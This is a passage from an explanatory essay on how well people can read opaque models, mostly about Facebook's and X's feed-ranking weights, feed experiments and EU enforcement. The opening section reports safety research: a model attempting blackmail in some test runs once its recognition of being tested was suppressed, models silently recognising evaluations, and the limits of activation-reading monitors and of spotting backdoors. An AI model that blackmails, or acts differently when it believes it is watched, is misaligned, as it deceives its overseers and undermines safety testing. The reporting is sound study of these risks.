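| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

A difference of 13 to 0 is unlikely to be luck. The list included broad words such as "experiment", so removing it may have affected more than test recognition. Still, the result is a serious warning about safety tests, because a perfect score depended partly on that recognition. It is also somewhat reassuring, since the altered model refused to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

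Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response if the description of the model's internal activity at any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, the model recognised a test in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks. It also did so in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, though it never wrote in those tests that it suspected one. The figure for real conversations was under 1%.

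A response counts if the description of any of its 50 tokens mentions a test, so even if only one description in a thousand did so wrongly, about 5% of responses would count by mistake. But false alarms that frequent would also have appeared in real conversations, so they probably don't explain the gap. The researchers also rewrote test questions in 11 sets of tests to sound more like real requests, and the measure fell or stayed the same in every set.

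The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model recognises one. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed less recognition than the model's own written reasoning. The 50 tokens often didn't include the short passage in which the model discussed the test, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. So when a description doesn't mention suspicion, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test.

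### The laboratories lower their sights

In 2025 Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In the longer run, he wanted something like an MRI scan for AI that would probably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, as well as vulnerability to jailbreaks. He expected this within five to ten years but worried that AI was advancing too fast for that to be soon enough.

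DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from complete explanations in December 2025. Nanda, who leads the team, said the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been almost useless for problems like the one with Sonnet 4.5, where subtracting one pair of activations had worked. His team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders also influenced him.

The team now starts with a problem that matters for future AI, such as stopping models from recognising tests, and looks for a version it can measure on current models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for an objective task that would show whether they have learned something true and useful. Nanda argues that this is now practical because current models already show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about.

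Anthropic's team followed on December 3, 2026, when Lindsey wrote in the *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would shift its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. A complete explanation of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its activity into text was working. Anthropic now uses translation tools as the basis for monitoring models in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

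Reliability matters a lot at this scale. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and that one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous. Out of a million conversations, it would correctly flag 90, miss 10 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Such a monitor could work as a first filter before a more careful check, but not as the only safeguard. A natural language autoencoder also takes too much compute to use on everything, because it generates about 500 tokens per activation. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the model's usual last step.

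### The case for complete explanations

The change of aims is sensible for teams that need results soon, but even better text readers may miss some of what a model does, because it may never appear in words. Sonnet 4.5 can break lines at roughly the right width, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. When it was just continuing a text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the directions for numbers did not move the line breaks. The numbers did appear when someone asked for the count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, with enough training, a harmful behaviour could become equally automatic, and the lens would then miss it.

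Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly worry that a model with a backdoor may be unable to describe its own trigger, even if a mechanistic method can detect it. Their verbalizer could also make its own inferences and present them as the model's, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence. Researchers are then relying on one opaque model to describe another. In one case, the team got around this by checking a description against an attribution graph, which was possible only because researchers had already developed attribution graphs.

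Amodei argues that fuller understanding could make possible what spotting individual problems cannot. People who could see everything a model was able to do might block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of finding them one at a time, or set firm limits on its errors in high-stakes uses. Nanda thinks the hope of proving that a model contains no deception is too narrow a reason to do interpretability. He is probably right that it should not be the main reason while such a proof is so far away. But a monitor that detects no deception does not prove that the model contains none, and such proof may be the assurance people want most for the most capable models.

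Practical tools also depend on the older research. The Jacobian lens treats the later layers of a transformer as roughly linear, an approach that Gurnee and colleagues trace partly to Elhage and colleagues' work on tiny transformers. The work on tiny transformers therefore helped produce a way to read much larger models with little compute. Researchers might not have done it if funders had supported only projects that promised practical results within 18 months.

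## Facebook's News Feed and what its own engineers could not explain

Recommendation systems use learned models to score posts, videos or products, and the scores determine what each person sees. Facebook's News Feed ranks posts for more than two billion people. Outsiders know an unusual amount about it because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave a large collection of internal documents to the US Congress in 2021. The documents include memos in which Facebook staff discuss what the ranking was doing and what they did not understand about it.

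### From a thousand posts to one score

When someone opens Facebook, the system gathers every new post from their friends, groups and pages. It also brings back posts they missed on earlier visits, and posts that have since started a conversation among their friends. On average, this gives more than a thousand candidates per person per day. According to Facebook (2021), a small model then picks about 500 of them, and larger neural networks estimate how likely the person is to like each post, comment on it or share it. For post $i$, viewer $j$ and time $t$, the system combines these estimates into one score:

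$$V_{ijt}=w_{ijt1}Y_{ijt1}+w_{ijt2}Y_{ijt2}+\dots+w_{ijtk}Y_{ijtk}$$

Each $Y$ is the predicted probability of one action, and each $w$ is the value given to that action. Posts appear in order of their scores, apart from final adjustments such as breaking up a run of videos.

The probabilities come from trained networks, so they are opaque in the same way as a language model's output. The values $w$ are also called weights, but people can choose them. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) explains that Facebook surveys users about which interactions they find meaningful and which posts were worth their time, and uses the answers when it combines the predictions.

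Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published a set of these values from 2018. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as an internal measure of success, and Facebook multiplied them by further factors depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Using the points directly as ranking weights is therefore a simplification, but it shows how the ranking works. Suppose the networks make these predictions about one user:

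| Action | Points | Friend's dog photo | Divisive political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 10% | 0% |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0% | 12% |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1% | 3% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2% | 3% |
| **Score** | | **1.55** | **1.75** |

The political post comes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the dog photo. If Facebook sets the weight of an angry reaction to zero, the political post's score drops to 1.15 and the photo moves ahead, even though the networks' predictions stay the same.

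### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook adopted this point system because people were interacting less. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, and that in December the company settled on a new measure called "meaningful social interactions". In January 2018, Mosseri announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said research had found passive viewing to be worse for people's well-being than contact with friends. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Internal memos also mention the fear that users might eventually leave.

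The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and meaningful to users. Yet in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

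Publishers and political parties had noticed that the new ranking favoured divisive and negative posts. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's successes was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

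Facebook's data scientists used the company's own data and reached a conclusion similar to that of BuzzFeed and the political parties. Those outside complaints could have been self-interested, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and parties may like to blame an algorithm for their own choices. The data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the heavy weight on reshares was making angry voices louder. In 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on the comments and shares they were likely to attract further down a chain of reshares. Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to all posts if it would substantially reduce interactions.

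The best-known part of the story is the weight Facebook gave the angry reaction, which Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced through the leaked documents in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. From 2017 Facebook counted each reaction emoji as five likes, and in 2018 it cut this to four. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The company rejected a staff proposal to weight emotions differently at the last minute. In 2020 it cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

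In the example above, the political post would still rank first if every reaction counted for 4 points, or if every reaction counted for 1.5. The September 2020 weights put the dog photo first, by 1.25 to 1.15. Treating all emotions alike therefore left the problem in place, though it may have seemed the neutral choice.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the emphasis on anger is misleading, because the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions. This is a fair objection, and anger was also the rarest of the new reactions. A 2020 document gives 429 million angry clicks a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry clicks would have earned about 2.1 billion points, against 55 billion for "love". But the angry clicks were concentrated on particular kinds of post, which could gain a lot from them.

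After the weight went to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. This is better evidence of harm than the complaints, because it comes from changing the system. But Merrill and Oremus don't say how large the improvements were, and Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the staff had made a narrower claim, that the change had unhealthy effects on politics and news on Facebook. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering this claim when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had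 a team to find and reduce such exploitation.

### What the engineers could and could not read

People at Facebook chose the weight on an angry reaction, and any engineer with access could read it. It was opaque to users only because Facebook kept it secret, which is the first of Burrell's three kinds of opacity. In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that it was weighting reactions "a little more than likes", when a reaction actually counted five times as much as a like.

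Reading a weight is much easier than predicting its effects. To encourage live video, Facebook raised its weight to as much as 600, which helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually suppressed a harmful post by halving its score, and even an employee who understood each rule could have missed that half a billion was still enough to reach the top of anyone's feed.

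The predictions were harder to interpret. The networks draw on thousands of signals, and no line of code shows why a network puts the chance of an angry reaction at 12% instead of 6%. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) reports that employees regarded ranking as far too complex to ever get right. One employee wrote a post mourning the loss of an internal tool that had helped staff understand why a given post ranked where it did.

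Even a complete explanation of the networks would not have covered how people reacted to them. When a party learns that attacks do well, it posts more attacks, users respond, and the models learn from those responses. The Polish party's decision to post more attacks was not stored in any parameter in January 2018, so no probe or sparse autoencoder could have found it. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire.

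Facebook's staff therefore often had to experiment on the whole system. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal document, describes a plan to test three emergency measures against inflammatory content: limiting the speed of reshares, limiting their depth, and ending the boost for predicted shares further down the chain. The team planned to try the measures for a month on 3% of users in most of the countries it considered most at risk, apart from the US, with another 1% for comparison. The logic is the same as in ablation, but the output was what people saw in countries where the team feared violence.

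### A fault that took months to trace

In October 2021 Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was supposed to push down posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had flagged as repeat offenders, but views of those posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide, according to an internal report obtained by The Verge (*A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content*, 2022). The engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then kept coming back until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The system had also failed to push down Russian state media and posts that probably contained nudity or violence.

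The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks, which doesn't mean half of what people saw was harmful. Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed five episodes but described the effects as small and temporary. It later said the report had "vastly overstated" the bug, according to TechHQ. Nobody outside the company had the data to settle the disagreement.

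Meta traced the fault to an ordinary software bug that entered the system in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for two years. The incident is therefore poor evidence that learned parameters are hard to understand. But it shows that engineers with full access to a large ranking system can watch it do the opposite of what they intended for months without knowing why. The public learned of the fault only because someone leaked the report.

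In another leaked document, written in 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team said they lacked an "adequate level of control and explainability" over how the company's systems used data, according to TechRadar's *Facebook doesn't really know where all your data goes, leak suggests*. As a result, they couldn't confidently promise that Facebook would not use a given kind of data for a given purpose. *Facebook Doesn't Know What It Does With Your Data* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2022) reports that they compared the company's data to a bottle of ink in which all kinds of user information were mixed together.

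Facebook replied that the document did not describe its extensive privacy controls and so could not show that it was breaking the rules, according to PhoneArena's *Leaked document warns that Facebook has no clue*. The document is about advertising and does not prove that the News Feed had the same problem. Where the problem exists, it comes before any question about neurons or features, because engineers who don't know which data reached a model will struggle to say what its predictions depend on.

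### The chronological feed experiment

The leaked memos are about what people posted and saw. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ranking also makes people more hostile to their political opponents. The experiment involved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the ranked feed.

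People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, their exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. On this evidence, ranking made the feed less civil but more reliable. People's political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly within three months.

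Meta was changing the ranked feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. In the experiment, that share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency changes could account for much of the difference.

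As a rough estimate, if the measures caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the ranked feed, then without them its share of untrustworthy content would have been 0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's. That is 22% lower, instead of 40.9%. But the drop overlapped with only the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and adjusting for this changes the 22% to about 32%. Neither figure is exact, because the two studies also define untrustworthy content differently. The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, but some protection probably remains.

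*Science*, which published the experiment, acknowledged in an editorial that the emergency measures may have affected the experiment's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public. Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, as good practice requires, but Meta was not required to register changes to the system they were studying.

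The criticism is less of a problem for the finding on attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment from the same project that cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The experiment found no measurable effect on any of the many outcomes studied, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a similar result for 23,377 users who saw about a third less from sources that shared their politics. If large cuts in exposure don't change attitudes within a few months, the emergency measures probably did not hide a large effect of ranking over the same period.

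These experiments still cannot show that the 2018 change was harmless. Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in the month they began, and had already removed part of the boost for reshares of civic posts. The participants' friends mostly kept the ranked feed and went on sharing what they found there. Most importantly, the experiments randomised readers, not publishers. If a political party writes nastier posts because ranking rewards them, both groups are exposed to those posts, so comparing the groups will not reveal the harm. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

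### What Meta discloses now

Meta's current public description of the feed is much more detailed than anything users had in 2018. It lists many of the more than 100 models that make predictions about each post and gives examples of the thousands of signals they use. The models estimate, for example, how long someone will look at a post, whether they will hide it, and how many more comments it will get if they share it. A predicted angry reaction now pushes a post down. Users can choose a tab that shows the newest posts first.

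But the description gives no weights. It sorts the predictions into three groups by how well they indicate that a post is valuable, and lists them alphabetically within each group. Readers can't tell how much an angry reaction lowers a post's ranking, or repeat the calculation for the dog photo with today's values. Meta also says that each prediction's influence varies with the person and the post, so a single list of weights would no longer be enough. The detailed account covers only posts from friends, groups and pages a user follows, although the feed now includes recommended posts from strangers. Meta says less about how it detects problematic posts, to stop people from gaming the system.

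Outsiders could learn more from data on what people see than from a list of signals. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) notes that researchers know little about whether Facebook's many ranking changes changed the visibility of news, and whether they mainly affected untrustworthy sources or all news pages. Bagchi and colleagues point out that European law could give researchers more access if regulators enforce it properly. They had measured the effect of the emergency changes with a Meta dataset on links shared on Facebook. As of September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset for two years.

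## X's published feed algorithm and what outsiders could learn from it

Unlike Meta, X (formerly Twitter) publishes the weights it gives to each predicted action. It released the code behind its recommended feed in 2023 and code for a replacement, built like a language model, in 2026. Even so, the best evidence about what the feed promotes comes from researchers who compared what real users saw.

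### What Twitter published in 2023

Twitter put the code for its "For you" feed online in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Like Facebook's system, it ranked posts by a weighted sum of the user's predicted actions. Twitter said it had chosen not to release the training data or the trained parameters, according to Social Media Today. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, notes that the lists of features were missing too.

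A readme file listed the weights on the actions. A repost counted for 1, a like for 0.5, a reply for 27 and a reply that the author then answered for 75. Twitter later changed the weight of a reply to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Another list that people shared at the time gave likes 30, reposts 20 and replies only 1, but it seems to have come from an earlier stage of the system that narrows down the candidates. People reading the same code could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether replies mattered.

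The release was still useful. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the formula seemed to ignore passive behaviour, such as pausing on a post, and that it weighted negative feedback heavily. Users could therefore improve their feeds by marking posts they didn't want.

The code also labelled posts by Musk, by Democrats and by Republicans. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, treats the label for Musk as evidence that the system preferred his posts. Twitter's engineers said the labels were only for measurement. The labels alone don't show which explanation is right, because a company might track a group's posts either to favour them or to check that it isn't favouring them.

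### The ranker derived from Grok

X released the code for its new system on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X (2026) describes the ranking model as a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from its sister company xAI. The ranking model uses a person's past actions to predict what they will do with each candidate post. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that the new system learns from data most of the signals that engineers had defined by hand in the older one.

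People still set the weights on the predictions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found a weighted sum of predictions for 22 actions in the May 2026 code, though it had assumed that hand-set weights had been removed.

| Release | What it added | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code and action weights | Training data, trained parameters |
| January 2026 | Code for the transformer-based system | Action weights, trained parameters, data |
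| May 2026 | A pipeline that anyone can run, with a small model | The live model's parameters |
| August 2026 | Action weights, filters, model settings | The live model's parameters, some rules and prompts, the advertising auction |

The May update came 16 weeks after the first release. Its model had only two layers, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026), an analysis that relied on several language models.

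The August release was far more informative. It made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. X also began letting frequent posters download a file showing whether it had labeled their account or posts. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could run the ranker themselves. But *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the live model's parameters among the things X left out, so anyone who runs the ranker has to use different parameters.

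Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that it matches the live system. The third-party check would matter more than another code release.

The public weights also keep changing. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted "not interested" click went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Mick describes this as a heavier penalty, but the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to 79. Mick also found that one switch was missing from the public code, so readers of the code couldn't confirm whether a new rule against posts that fish for replies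 was in force.

### Why the code doesn't show what the feed promotes

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post written with AI help, goes through the August code in detail. The model makes about 60 predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The system adds up the weighted predictions and then adjusts the result. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and lowers the score of each extra post by the same author.

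People divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. This is wrong because the weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it already has. The 2023 claim that a reply was worth 27 reposts made the same mistake.

Suppose the model makes these predictions for one viewer, and ignore everything else:

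| | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Insulting post, first set of parameters | 4% | 6% | 0.05% | 0.20 |
| Insulting post, second set of parameters | 4% | 6% | 0.12% | 0.04 |

The insulting post ranks above the article with the first set of parameters and below it with the second. The code and the action weights are identical in both cases, and the only difference is seven reports per 10,000 views, so someone who had read every line of the August release could not tell which post would rank higher.

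Leibniz-HBI argues that any political bias is now in the trained model. In its view, the model learned to favour whatever gets strong reactions, and populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of those reactions. This hypothesis is plausible, but nobody can test it by reading the code.

Publishing the parameters would allow better tests, but researchers would still need a representative sample of posts and realistic histories for viewers, since the predictions depend on each viewer's history. They would also have to choose another way of ordering posts to compare the feed with, because a feed promotes a post only relative to an alternative. As at Facebook, the parameters don't contain people's reactions, such as whom they follow after seeing a post.

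### What researchers found by experiment

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the feed as it was in February 2023, just before the first code release. For 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the first ten in a chronological feed, then asked the users about them. Among the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

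Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but not its political choices. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, users saw less anger and hostility, but also fewer tweets from the other political side. The study measured single samples of tweets and immediate reactions, so it can't show whether the feed changes anyone's opinions over time.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, studied opinions directly. They paid 4,965 active US users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and chose the feed for each person at random. X was not involved. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds:

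| Share of posts | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm favoured conservative posts more than liberal ones, and cut posts from news organisations by more than half. None of the action weights Twitter had published a few months earlier was specific to politics or news. Musk's views can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm already prioritised right-wing content in 2016.

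About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the study. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and their hostility to the other party did not change.

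Switching the algorithm *off* had no significant effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people start following conservative activists while using the algorithmic feed and keep following them after switching it off. In the Facebook experiment, moving people to a chronological feed also had no effect on their attitudes. But the participants had already spent years with a ranked feed, so this result is weaker evidence that ranking is harmless than it seemed.

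The main weakness is that the effect comes from only about 1,200 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed themselves. They were older and better educated than the other participants. Adjusting for these differences did not change the result, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured. Most participants also self-reported whether they had kept to their assigned feed. Still, an index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, which would happen by chance only about once in 250 times if the feed had no effect, so the result is worth taking seriously, though it needs repeating.

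Unlike those two experiments, a 2025 study by Piccardi and colleagues in *Science* isolated one kind of content. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. A language model identified posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and the extension moved them up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

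This is strong evidence that the order of posts affects hostility, and it shows that outsiders can test a change to the ranking without a company's permission. It doesn't show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because the researchers tested a reordering they had designed themselves.

All three experiments took place before X released the Grok-derived system in January 2026, so that system's effects could differ in size or kind from those the experiments found. X is also still changing its algorithm. In October 2026 Musk said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

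More recent work suggests that treating every reaction as approval is still a problem. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, trace a conflict between users' values and their feeds to the kinds of engagement that X optimises for. Stanford HAI's summary of the finding, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says that the feed wrongly counts outrage as interest. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the study also found that people who call themselves Democrats got more ragebait, and that the reason is unclear.

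### Could looking inside the ranker help?

Experiments on users can find such patterns without finding their cause. Conservative posts might do well because of what the ranking model learned, which posts the system gathers before ranking, or a rule applied afterwards. Someone with access to the live system could try to tell these causes apart.

A few researchers have used sparse autoencoders on recommendation models. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), the clearest example, studies popularity bias, the tendency to recommend items that are already popular. The researchers invented users who strongly preferred either popular or unpopular items, ran them through a trained recommender, and looked for entries in the autoencoder's dictionary that responded differently to the two groups. They turned those entries up or down to change the recommendations.

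Many recommenders score an item by multiplying each number in a list for the user by the matching number in a list for the item, then adding the results. Suppose a user's list is (1, 2), where the first number represents interest in documentaries and the second a preference for popular films. A blockbuster with the list (0.5, 1) scores 2.5, and an obscure documentary with (1.5, 0.2) scores 1.9. If a researcher reduces the user's second number to 0.5, the blockbuster's score falls to 1.0 and the documentary, at 1.6, ranks higher.

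The numbers in real models have no such labels, so the sparse autoencoder first has to find the popularity direction. In tests on three public datasets, adjusting the entries made recommendations fairer to less popular items with little loss of accuracy.

*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tries to make the method more general. It attaches a sparse autoencoder to an existing recommender, links the autoencoder's entries to recognisable concepts, and uses them to adjust the model. It notes that many recommenders aren't transformers, and that data on which users chose which items is itself sparse. That sparsity is a reason for caution, since sparse data helps sparse autoencoders produce convincing features even in random language models. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) looks for features in matrix factorisation, a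 much simpler method that gives each user and item a short list of numbers.

These studies used research models far smaller than the ones that run commercial feeds, so they show only that the method can work. An outsider could try it on the two-layer model X released in May, but the result would be only a hypothesis about the live model.

With access to the live model, an auditor could look for a direction that separates conservative from liberal posts. To check whether the model uses it for ranking, the auditor would have to remove the direction, rank the same posts for the same users again, and see whether the conservative share dropped. X's design would make this easier because, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the model scores each candidate independently of the others, so an auditor could test posts one at a time.

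Auditors could run many useful tests without access to the model's internals. If X let them send real user histories to the live ranker, they could change one action weight and measure which posts moved up. That would answer most questions about the weights, but inspecting the internals would be more useful for finding out why the model makes a particular prediction.

### What European law requires

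The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights to this kind of information. Online platforms that recommend content must explain in their terms of service, in plain language, the main criteria they use and why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish code, numerical weights or trained parameters.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Each year, they must assess whether their service, including the design of its recommendation systems, creates serious risks to society, and they must reduce the risks they find. They must pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers data for studying these risks. If regulators ask, they must explain how their algorithms work and how they tested them.

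These duties suit a ranking model better than a demand for code, because they concern the model's effects. But a platform writes its own risk assessment, so it can leave things out. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed the Grok chatbot, although X had built it into the platform. X had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 of children.

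### The cases against X

The European Commission, which enforces these rules for the largest platforms, opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and to preserve records of future changes. It also demanded access to some of X's technical interfaces. The Commission can therefore examine parts of the system that no outside researcher has seen.

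In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, or about $140 million, according to SQ Magazine's *X open sources feed algorithm* (2026). The decision covered misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data, but not what the feed promotes. X appealed in February 2026, arguing that the investigation was superficial and had violated its right to defend itself. The Commission had also ordered X to plan fixes for the archive and researcher access, and it approved the plan in July, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

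It is still unclear what the feed promotes. Six days after X published its new code in January 2026, the Commission began an investigation into Grok and extended its 2023 case to cover X's switch to a Grok-based recommendation system. X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and had restricted Grok's editing of images of real people. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle wrote that the outcome of the Grok investigation was still pending, and there appears to be no decision on the recommendation system either.

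The Commission has gone further with TikTok, preliminarily finding in November 2026 that its feed breaks the DSA by drawing people into harmful "rabbit holes" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission told the company to change the feed. After a preliminary finding, the company can see the evidence and reply before any final decision. If the Commission then confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as it explained in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

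## Two Sigma's trading models and the parameters changed unnoticed

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager that trades largely by computer model, has what outsiders studying X's feed lack: access to the live models, their parameters and their data. It still invested its clients' money using altered models for almost two years.

### From forecasts to trades

A quantitative trading firm uses models to predict how the prices of stocks and other assets will move. It combines the predictions into one forecast per asset, and an optimiser turns the forecasts into holdings. For a single stock, a standard textbook rule is

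$$h=\frac{\mu}{\gamma\sigma^2}$$

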